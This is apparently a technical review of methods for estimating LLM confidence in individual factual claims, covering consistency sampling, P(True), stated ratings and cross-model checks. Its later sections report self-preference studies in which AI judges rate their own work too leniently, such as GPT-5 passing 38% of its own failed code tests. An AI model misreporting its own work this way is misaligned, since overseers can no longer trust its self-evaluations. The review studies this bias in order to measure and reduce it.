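*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared five confidence scores on seven open models from 2023 and 2024: two sizes of Llama 3, two of Mistral and three of Qwen2. The prompts came from three collections. Bios contains requests for biographies of 500 people, LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu lists 7,917 subjects drawn from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and labelled each claim using evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search.

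The five scores were the consistency score over all twenty samples, the same score without the samples that didn't mention the claim, P(True) with and without the topic in the prompt, and a stated rating. Llama-3-8B, one of the smaller models, had these results:

| Confidence score | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, LongFact | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all samples | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.773 |
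| Consistency, silent samples left out | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.585 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.143 | 0.698 |
| P(True), with topic | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.744 |
| Stated rating | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 0.669 |

On biographies, consistency over all samples was best on both measures, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern. Across these three models, consistency had an ECE between 0.10 and 0.14, compared with about 0.30 for P(True) on isolated claims.

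Excluding samples that didn't mention a claim made the confidence scores much worse. Suppose a model invents a school for someone, and only one of twenty other biographies names the same school. If the other nineteen don't mention any school, excluding them gives a score of 1/1, or full confidence, while counting all twenty gives 0.05. Other samples seem to omit invented details more often than they contradict them, so an omission is useful evidence against a claim. However, counting omissions also gives low scores to true but minor details.

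On LongFact, by contrast, the stated rating had the lowest ECE, 0.035, but it separated true claims from false ones less well than consistency did. Its low ECE is probably due to the high share of true claims. The rating's Brier score of 0.120, together with its low calibration error and weak discrimination, implies that roughly 85% of the LongFact claims were true. In Llama-3-8B's biographies, under half were. A model that rates almost everything at eight or nine out of ten will look well calibrated on LongFact and badly overconfident on the biographies, even if it separates true claims from false ones no better on LongFact.

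Larger models gave better ratings. On biographies, the ECE of the stated rating fell from 0.415 for Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters to 0.114 with 72 billion, and it also fell with size for Llama 3 and Mistral. Discrimination improved less, with Qwen2's AUROC rising from 0.642 to 0.716. Consistency hardly depended on size, and its AUROC on biographies was between 0.798 and 0.838 for all seven models.

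Bouchard and colleagues found the same ranking on newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions from a new set on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. It also produced ten more samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims, discarded subjective ones and labelled the rest against the Wikipedia article on the subject. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another then estimated how strongly each sample supported each claim. For stated confidence, the model that had written the text chose one of six phrases, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The results on biographies were as follows:

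| Model | AUROC, consistency | AUROC, stated | ECE, consistency | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The science and geography questions were harder to grade. Consistency reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.72 on them, and stated confidence 0.58 to 0.65. Llama 4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.06 there, the lowest that Bouchard and colleagues measured for any claim-level score, but its AUROC was 0.63. Good calibration was rare, with an ECE below 0.10 in only three of the 140 combinations they tried (14 scores, five models and two sets of prompts).

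More elaborate methods did little better than the simple consistency score. One group of methods builds a graph that links each claim to every sample that supports it, then measures how central the claim is. The best of these graph scores had the highest AUROC in seven of the ten model and question-set pairings, but the consistency score was never more than 0.01 behind and needed about a third as many comparisons. The consistency score also needed few samples. Increasing the number from one to three raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and using more than five made almost no difference.

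Consistency and self-assessment do make partly different mistakes, so combining them helps. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* starts from a weighted average of two scores $A$ and $B$ with weight $\alpha$ on $A$, and then adjusts the weight by a small constant $\gamma$ times their difference. Written out, the result is

$$\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B-\gamma(B-A)^2$$

so the adjustment is a penalty for disagreement. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.496, whereas scores of 0 and 1 give 0.4. For Llama-3-8B on biographies, combining consistency with the stated rating in this way gave an ECE of 0.041 and an AUROC of 0.852. The plain weighted average had almost the same AUROC, 0.844, but an ECE of 0.109. The researchers chose the constants on a separate validation set, so the improvement in calibration isn't free of labels.

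All of these scores come from models not trained for the task. Methods such as CURE and LoVeC use correctness labels to train a model to state its confidence more accurately.

### Averages over a whole response hide errors

A model can look much better calibrated when researchers grade whole responses instead of single claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* defines a response's confidence as the average confidence of its claims, and its label as the share of them that are true. The tables for the three smaller models allow 45 comparisons between the two levels, and ECE was higher for claims in 41 of them. For Mistral-7B's biographies, for example, P(True) with the topic in the prompt had an ECE of 0.083 per response and 0.248 per claim.

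Averaging confidence over a response lets errors on individual claims cancel. Suppose a response makes ten claims. The model gives five of them a confidence of 0.9 and the other five 0.3, and three claims in each group are true. The average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.6, so the response adds nothing to the calibration error. But the model overrated the first group by 0.3 and underrated the second by the same amount. Because the two groups are equally accurate, the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which group to check.

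The Brier score is also lower for responses than for claims, but part of the difference comes from the labels themselves. A claim's label is 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. The same confidence has zero error on a response whose label is exactly 0.6. The drop from 0.178 to 0.033 for Llama-3-8B's consistency score on biographies is therefore little evidence of how well the model's confidence matches the accuracy of its answers.

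An average might still be good enough for ranking responses, which is one way to use self-grades in training. Bouchard and colleagues measured the correlation between a response's average consistency score and its share of supported claims. On biographies, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.73 for the five models. On science and geography, it ranged from 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.09 for Llama 4, whose ranking would be close to random. These correlations are across answers to different prompts, so they partly reflect that the model knows some subjects better than others. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, where those subject differences are absent, so the ranking could be worse.

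### Why sentences are harder to grade than claims

Checking sentences takes less computation than checking claims because no model has to split the text into claims, and there are about a fifth as many sentences. But in Bouchard and colleagues' main comparison, sentence-level scores did worse than claim-level scores for every combination of model and prompts. The best sentence-level AUROC was 0.716, for Llama 4's biographies, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro on science and geography was 0.573.

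One reason is that a sentence containing several facts gets a single label. Suppose a biography says that Mary was queen of England and Ireland from July 1554 until her death. The sentence is false because the year should be 1553, although four of its five claims are true. If another sample calls her queen of England until her death but gives no starting date, it doesn't support the whole sentence, so the consistency score falls. The score would fall just as much if the biography's date were right. For a long sentence, the score partly measures whether other samples happen to include the same combination of details.

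The sentence labels are also noisier than the claim labels. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of Gemini's verdicts, half positive and half negative. The two graders agreed on 89 to 92% of the claims, depending on which model had written them, but on 82 to 85% of the sentences. Random labelling errors pull a measured AUROC towards 0.5, so some of the gap between claims and sentences may come from grading errors.

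Smaller units don't suit every method, however. Bouchard and colleagues also tested scores that turn each claim into a question, ask the model that question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar approach on larger units containing several facts. On single claims, the best of Bouchard and colleagues' question-based scores reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.65. They give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so when asked for her profession, the model can give a different correct answer each time, and its answers disagree even though the claim is true. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this, but the question already contains the answer. For biographies, question-based scores worked better on whole sentences, because a question about all her professions has one complete answer.

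### Dropping doubtful claims without retraining

The evidence is strongest for filtering. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were labeled correct. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half, that share rose to about 90%. Accuracy also rose for every other model and on both sets of prompts, by varying amounts.

Of 1,000 claims, 720 are true. The filter keeps 500, of which 450 are true, and removes 230 of the 280 false claims along with 270 true ones. More than half of the claims it removes are true, so a low score would be a poor reason to label a claim false, though it can justify leaving the claim out if the reader can do without those 270 true claims.

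Filtering claims by consistency may also remove the interesting ones and favour the bland ones. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divided each response into five equal parts and found that average consistency was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that openings and conclusions contain general remarks that recur across samples, such as that somebody is famous or made a significant impact. Specific facts about a person's life or career tend to come in between and vary from sample to sample. P(True) and stated ratings instead fell steadily from the beginning of the response to the end.

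Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered text is more accurate but also sounds more certain, and that readers can't see which claims the filter removed. Their software therefore returns the original response and each claim's score along with the shortened version.

A filter needs a threshold, and finding a good one takes labelled claims. Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen on one of their two prompt sets would work on the other. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For Llama 4 on science and geography, the consistency score had an F1 of 0.829 with a threshold chosen on biographies, compared with 0.844 with one chosen on the same kind of question. They concluded that thresholds carry over with little loss. But 73.4% of Llama 4's claims on the science and geography set were correct, so a program that accepted every claim would have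 a precision of 0.734, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.85. Neither threshold had a higher F1 than using no filter, and the test provides little evidence about whether a stricter filter would carry over.

One can also reject whole answers. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that refusing the tenth of biography requests with the lowest confidence raised the share of true claims from 0.475 to 0.528 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.403 to 0.465 for Mistral-7B. The 0.465 is hard to explain, because if all answers counted equally, the share would rise only to 0.403/0.9, or 0.448, even if the rejected tenth contained no true claims. Either the rejected answers were unusually long or the calculation contains a mistake.

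A third option is to correct the doubtful parts. Abbasli and colleagues describe a method by Yuan and colleagues that calibrates confidence fact by fact and rewrites incorrect facts. Tests of the method measured how accurate the corrections were, not whether the confidence scores matched the facts.

### Short answers and questions with false premises

Abbasli and colleagues tested claim-level confidence on two sets of short questions, using six models. For TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, they tested on 1,500 questions. For TruthfulQA, the set built around common misconceptions, they used half of its 817 questions. In their method, GPT-4o-mini splits the model's response into claims of at most 15 words, usually three to six of them. Each claim $c$ then gets a mixture of two scores:

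$$\text{confidence}(c)=\alpha\,\text{freq}(c)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}(c)$$

Here $\text{freq}(c)$ is the share of sampled responses that contain the claim, and $\text{ver}(c)$ is the average token probability where token probabilities are available and the model's stated confidence otherwise. Where possible, the weight $\alpha$ is tuned separately for each model on labelled questions. The scores can also be rescaled afterwards.

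The abstract states that splitting responses into claims and rescaling the scores reduces ECE on factual questions. The results on TriviaQA are more mixed. For comparison, the plain method in this table is the length-adjusted probability of the answer's tokens, except for DeepSeek-R1, where it is stated confidence in the whole answer:

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, claim-level | AUROC, plain | AUROC, claim-level |
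|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.532 | 0.549 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.621 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.547 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.594 | 0.618 |

The claim-level method improved calibration for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o but worsened it for three other models. The study has no claim-level result for the sixth model, GPT-4. For Qwen2.5, rescaling the plain scores worked better than the claim-level method, with an ECE of 0.044.

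GPT-4o's ECE of 0.006 came from setting $\alpha=1$, so the claim-level score used only the share of samples and not the model's own verdict on the claim. The same score had a much lower AUROC than the plain token probabilities, 0.623 against 0.765. The claim-level score is therefore better for estimating how often GPT-4o is right at a given level of confidence, while the token probabilities are better for picking out wrong answers.

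On TruthfulQA, the claim-level method's ECE for GPT-4o rose to 0.412. Cross-examination, in which a second model questions the first over several rounds and looks for contradictions, had an ECE of 0.112 but used about ten model calls per question, compared with six for the claim-level method. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o confidently states common misconceptions, and that these can't be detected from confidence alone. This is plausible, but their numbers don't establish it. One reason is that the TruthfulQA run used $\alpha=0$, so it relied entirely on stated confidence, and comparing its ECE with 0.006 partly compares two different scores.

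A second problem is that the error may run in the opposite direction from the one Abbasli and colleagues describe. The study also reports the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted answers as answers are added one by one, starting with the most confident. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA this average was 0.002. The AUROC was only 0.370, so wrong answers tended to have high confidence and would have raised the average. For it to be this low, the labels must have marked almost every answer correct. If so, the ECE of 0.412 would come from confidence that was far too low. But it would be surprising for GPT-4o to get nearly everything right on a test made of misconceptions, so the labels may be wrong.

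### Tests where the right answer is known

Two studies from 2026 avoided the uncertainty about labels by using questions with a fixed answer that a simple program can check. However, both graded only a single final answer per response.

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, asked five models about the contents of tables. On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% and was right 76.2% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.522. On the same questions, P(True) did little better than chance for the three models Voss tested it on, with AUROCs of 0.507 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.568 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.608 for GPT-4o-mini. On TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.423 to 0.768. Gemini again had the lowest value, which means that its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than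 its right ones.

Agreement between answers was more reliable. On TableBench, agreement among five samples had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.85 for the three models Voss tested this way. Voss also proposed giving the model the same table in four file formats and checking whether its answer stays the same. This variant had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the Wikipedia tables. The exception was Gemini, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812, higher than that of agreement between formats.

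P(True) had an AUROC of about 0.75 for single claims in biographies but failed on tables. This may be because recognizing a familiar fact is easier than noticing a mistake in counting rows or adding a column, which requires redoing the count or sum. Voss's prompts for P(True) also included no graded examples, which Kadavath and colleagues had found important.

The same study shows that rescaling can't improve discrimination. Fitting a curve to labelled answers cut the ECE of Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence from 0.315 to 0.029 but left its AUROC at 0.518. Adding facts about the question, such as the size of the table and the complexity of the wording, raised the AUROC to 0.619. So the improvement came from information about question difficulty that the model's stated confidence did not reflect.

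Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, studied longer reasoning in science and mathematics. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens for simple arithmetic to 2,403 for graduate-level science. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately and decided whether it was correct. The researchers chose questions with fixed answers because they couldn't have separated a language model judge's errors from errors in the confidence scores.

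Of the four methods applied to whole responses, only agreement between the final answers of ten samples was well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) were usually close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Claim Conditioned Probability gave long responses scores that were too low, because it multiplies the scores of all the words. A thousand words scored 0.99 each give a product of about 0.00004.

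Müller and colleagues warn that ECE can mislead when all scores cluster around the model's average accuracy, which is how Model A in the earlier example achieved its perfect result. Their main summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, can also mislead, because it can be perfect even if accuracy rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 while confidence goes from 0 to 1. Their calibration plots are better evidence, and the plots for answer agreement lie close to the ideal line.

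This study grades only the final answer, so it is less relevant to paragraphs full of facts. A response can reach the right number through a false statement and still be counted as correct. Agreement is also easier to check when the answers are numbers or letters, because a program can directly test whether two of them match.

### Claims that build on earlier mistakes

Scores for single claims usually treat each claim as independent, but a model writes each sentence to fit what came before. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then makes up a whole career to match. Several samples contained much the same false story, so consistency was high. But when the researchers asked the model about the person's profession in a separate conversation, its answers varied, so the earlier agreement had come from the context.

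Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, uses this difference. The model turns each claim into up to three questions and answers them several times without seeing the original text. It then estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the ones before it. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's faithfulness, $F$. Because an early invention can affect what follows, the method carries the lack of faithfulness forward with a weight that shrinks with distance:

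$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

Suppose the first claim has a faithfulness of 0.2, the next two have 1, and $\lambda$ is set so that the effect halves with each step. The three weights are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the two later claims are still treated as doubtful even though the model's separate answers agree with them. The final uncertainty score combines each claim's weight with ordinary consistency.

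Fan and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on biographies and LongFact. Average faithfulness in biographies ranged from 0.679 for a Mistral model to 0.927 for GPT-4o, and on LongFact it was above 0.9 for all five models they list. They suggest that the biographies cover less well-known subjects, about which a model has more to invent. Question-based scores did poorly in Bouchard and colleagues' tests, but those results don't directly count against Fan and colleagues' method, which looks for contradictions and keeps the consistency score. For example, an answer that calls Katherine Ryan a comedian doesn't contradict the claim that she was an actor. However, the same model writes the questions, answers them and judges the contradictions, so one confusion could affect all three steps.

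Bouchard and colleagues' figures also suggest that false claims tend to appear in the same sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies averaged 4.9 claims per sentence, and 72.3% of the claims were correct. If errors were independent, about 20% of sentences would contain none ($0.723^{4.9}$), but the grader accepted 46%. Lenient grading of sentences may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

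The claims are clustered within biographies, so the measurements are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent claims. The 500 biographies by Llama 4 contained 7,972 claims for testing, or about 16 each. If the correlation between labels in the same biography were 0.2, a standard formula from survey statistics would divide the sample size by 1 + 15 × 0.2, or 4, giving an effective sample of about 2,000 independent claims. That is plenty for estimating an overall AUROC, but a single topic or a narrow range of confidence would have far fewer.

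### What the labels and prompts leave out

Most claim-level results rest on biographies and on labels from language models, and both may make the consistency score look better than it is. Nearly all biographies give a date of birth, a nationality and a profession, so these details come up in every sample, and a model that is guessing will give different ones each time. Answers about a mountain or a scientific law don't follow such a fixed pattern, which might explain why discrimination was worse there. Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles for these questions and note that the results may not apply to obscure subjects, about which models invent more.

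Their labels also depend on Wikipedia. The grading prompt instructed Gemini to reject any claim containing information that the article lacked, so true details missing from the article counted as errors. Facts that Wikipedia includes are probably also the ones that models have seen most often and repeat most consistently. Some of the measured AUROC may therefore reflect how well known a fact is, which would be of little help to an editor checking an unusual claim.

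Splitting responses into claims appears to cause few problems. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misrepresented the original response, though 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. The verdicts on the claims are less certain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts of all five models, including its own. GPT-4o agreed with 91.8% of Gemini's verdicts on Gemini's claims and 92.0% of its verdicts on GPT-4o's claims, so there is no sign that Gemini's grading favoured its own claims. But two models can misread an article in the same way and so agree on a wrong verdict.

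## Whether a model judges its own text fairly

When Gemini graded its own biographies, it had Wikipedia articles to compare them with. In a self-grade, the model has no such reference. It may favour text because it is its own, which researchers call self-preference, or it may miss an error because it still holds the false belief that led to it. Suppose a model wrongly writes that Mary I's reign began in July 1554. If it would reject that date in someone else's text, the problem is self-preference, and hiding the author might solve it. If it believes the date, it will accept it whoever wrote the text, so hiding the author won't help.

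### What authorship labels do

Since 2023, researchers have reported that models favour their own text when judging. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that judges better at recognizing their own text favoured it more, while Wataoka and colleagues attributed the effect to familiarity, because judges preferred text they found predictable. Others questioned how much of the preference was bias, since a strong model's own answer is often the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from an equally capable model. That study attributed almost 90% of the apparent self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

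In their own experiment, Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences about events, characters, settings and style, and repeat this 30 times. The chosen sets reflect a model's taste but contain none of its prose. A simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without knowing who had chosen them.

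Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied, average self-preference was 0.003 points. But when the analysis let the effect vary from judge to judge, its standard deviation was about half a point, so some judges may favour their own sets while others mark their own down.

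For the second experiment, the researchers paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally, one chosen by the judge and one by another model. The judge scored each set again under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half the labels were false. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when the label attributed them to the judge. Who had really chosen them made no measurable difference. The table shows how far each label moved the average score from the judge's earlier, blind scores:

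| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

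Six judges gave a bonus under one label and a penalty under the other. Familiarity can't explain this, because they scored the same set each time. Chae and colleagues suggest that labeling the work as the judge's own shifts the score one way from what the judge would give with no label, and labeling it as somebody else's shifts it the other way. They leave open how models represent the distinction internally. The gap between the two labels is firmer evidence than the division into bonus and penalty, which depends on a comparison with earlier runs that had no label. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, gave lower scores under both labels than it did without one.

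In a repeat of the experiment with 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The experiments all tested opinions about whole pieces of work, so they don't show whether a label would change a judgment about a factual claim, such as a date. A self-grading program can avoid the risk by presenting each claim in a new prompt without naming an author, as is usual for P(True).

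Leaving a claim in the conversation where the model wrote it is riskier. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own output, and let the model continue. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, which means that a typical model that recovers from 80 mistakes in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same mistakes in its own output. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, and reasoning models had little or none. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors but often didn't use it.

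Hiding the author doesn't always help much, though. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. This is hard to reconcile with the blind result of Chae and colleagues, unless part of the bias comes from a model making the same error when it answers and when it judges. A judge that is wrong about a treatment will recommend it in its own answer and then rank that answer highly, even if it has no preference for its own work, while outside judges that don't make the error will rank it lower.

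### Recognizing one's own text

A model judging unlabelled text can favour its own work because it wrote it only if something in the text reveals the author. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested whether models recognise their own text. They collected responses to 250 prompts for summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. In one format, a model saw its own response beside another model's and had to pick its own. In the other, it saw a single response and had to decide whether it had written it.

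Accuracy at recognizing their own text varied widely between models and tasks. It was higher when models compared two responses, and closer to chance when they judged a single one. Much of the apparent recognition came from models tending to claim the text they considered better. They easily recognized their own text beside a weaker model's, but did worse than chance beside a stronger model's. Quality explains only part of the result, because the fitted results put most models above chance even against equally rated models.

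The researchers also asked the models which response was better. For pairs of responses, recognition and preference shared 61 to 89% of their variance, depending on the type of task. For single responses, the range was 4 to 75%. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes preference, since perceived quality could cause both.

Training experiments give better evidence of a causal link. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to recognize their own text and then had them rank responses to a standard set of instructions. In the training format closest to this task, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own responses up by 0.76 places on average and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B, however, mostly moved its own down. When the researchers instead trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's responses up by 1.14 places.

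All of these tests used whole responses. A ten-word claim offers far fewer clues to its author, and in most claim-level studies another program has extracted and reworded the claim. A model's ability to recognize its own text is therefore unlikely to be a large source of error when it grades isolated claims, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### When the same belief writes and grades

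*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closer to testing single claims because its twelve judges gave separate yes-or-no verdicts. In one experiment, the judges decided whether a program passed a particular test, and the researchers knew the true result. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these (38%) as passed. When programs by unrelated models failed tests, it marked an average of 1.9% as passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 30% of its own failed tests as passed, compared with an average of 17% for unrelated models. Qwen 3 235B was slightly stricter with itself, at 6.3% compared with 7.6%.

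Strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, which accounts for some of GPT-5's gap. But even on tests that both models' programs had failed, GPT-5 was about five times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's. Pombal and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same result would appear if GPT-5 misread a problem in the same way when writing the program and when judging it. The nine open models in the study were more lenient with programs they recognized as their own than with those they didn't. That suggests authorship matters, although a program may also seem familiar because it follows the judge's own reasoning.

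Tsui's results suggest that shared mistakes are common. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author didn't help the models catch the rest, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

Repeated sampling can't expose such errors if the model makes them every time. Let $q$ be the probability that a model makes a certain claim in response to a prompt. Over $n$ independent samples, the consistency score has an average of $q$ and a standard deviation of

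$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If 95% of a model's biographies wrongly say Mary's reign began in 1554, twenty samples will give that claim a score of 0.95, plus or minus about 0.05. Two thousand samples will reduce the uncertainty to 0.005, but the score will still be 0.95. More samples improve the estimate of how often the model makes the claim but add no information about whether it is true. Abbasli and colleagues suspected errors of this kind in GPT-4o's answers on TruthfulQA.

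Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models repeat a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. With 50 samples per question, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered less consistently but was no less accurate. Writing out its reasoning lowered mini's error rate in high-agreement cases from 39% to 28%. These are single final answers to unusually hard questions, so such consistent errors are probably less common in biographies.

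### Adding a second model's answers

A different model may not share the mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to supplement self-consistency. They sample $n$ responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$ from the model under test and $n$ from each of $m$ models in a comparison group, then measure the similarity in meaning $s$ between pairs of responses. The first term is the model's disagreement with itself:

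$$U_{\text{self}}=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(r_k,r_j)$$

The second is how much less similar its responses are to those of the group, written $r_j^{(i)}$ for model $i$, than to each other:

$$U_{\text{cross}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(r_k,r_j)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s\bigl(r_k,r_j^{(i)}\bigr)$$

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the group's answers, the two terms are 0.05 (1 − 0.95) and 0.55 (0.95 − 0.40). Their sum is 0.60, so the answer counts as doubtful despite the model's consistency. The self-similarity cancels in the sum, leaving one minus the average similarity to the group, so the method in effect measures whether other models give the same answer.

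The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, taking two samples from each model instead of ten from one. Compared with self-consistency alone, the sum raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, by 0.14 on CoQA, whose questions about a passage form a conversation, and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. Gains were moderate for general trivia and small for school mathematics, TruthfulQA and questions about scientific papers. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

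Filtering improved less than these gains might suggest. After dropping the least certain fifth of HotpotQA answers, 69.2% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 66.2% when self-consistency was used to decide which answers to drop. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models is most useful when there is one correct answer, so that models agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. By contrast, two good summaries of an article can differ without either being wrong.

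The method also compares whole responses. Two biographies of Mary that differ only in one date would mean nearly the same thing, so the wrong date would hardly affect the score. The method could obviously be adapted to check each claim against biographies sampled from other models, but Hamidieh and colleagues didn't test this.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a method that needs less compute and responds to individual words. A second model reads the finished answer, and the score is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. In the paper's example, one model dates the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and the second gives that year a low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for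 the first model's own uncertainty.

Models make many errors with less confidence than they have in their correct answers, so their own token probabilities can help detect those errors. When Llama-3-8B answered TriviaQA questions, its token probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 when Qwen2.5-7B read the answers. Gorbett and Jana argue that no signal from within a model can reveal its confident errors, which is true of errors made with the same confidence as correct answers.

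Models also share some mistakes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past stock prices. Both were right more than 90% of the time, but they failed together over twice as often as chance would predict. If each were wrong on 8% of questions and they failed together exactly twice as often as chance, the second model would also be wrong on 16% of the questions the first got wrong. The second model could still catch most of the first one's errors, but a verdict that depends on a second model is not a self-grade.

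### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it, so a model might catch mistakes that it couldn't avoid making. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes many trial divisions, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. A sum is no easier to check than to work out, but the model can check it by a different method. If it has added 47 and 38 to get 85, it can subtract 38 from 85, and a slip in the addition may not recur in the subtraction. These checks require the model to do a calculation, which P(True) doesn't. The easy way to check a program is to run it on inputs with known results. The model's own judgement can be much less reliable than running the program, as GPT-5's verdicts on its own failed programs show.

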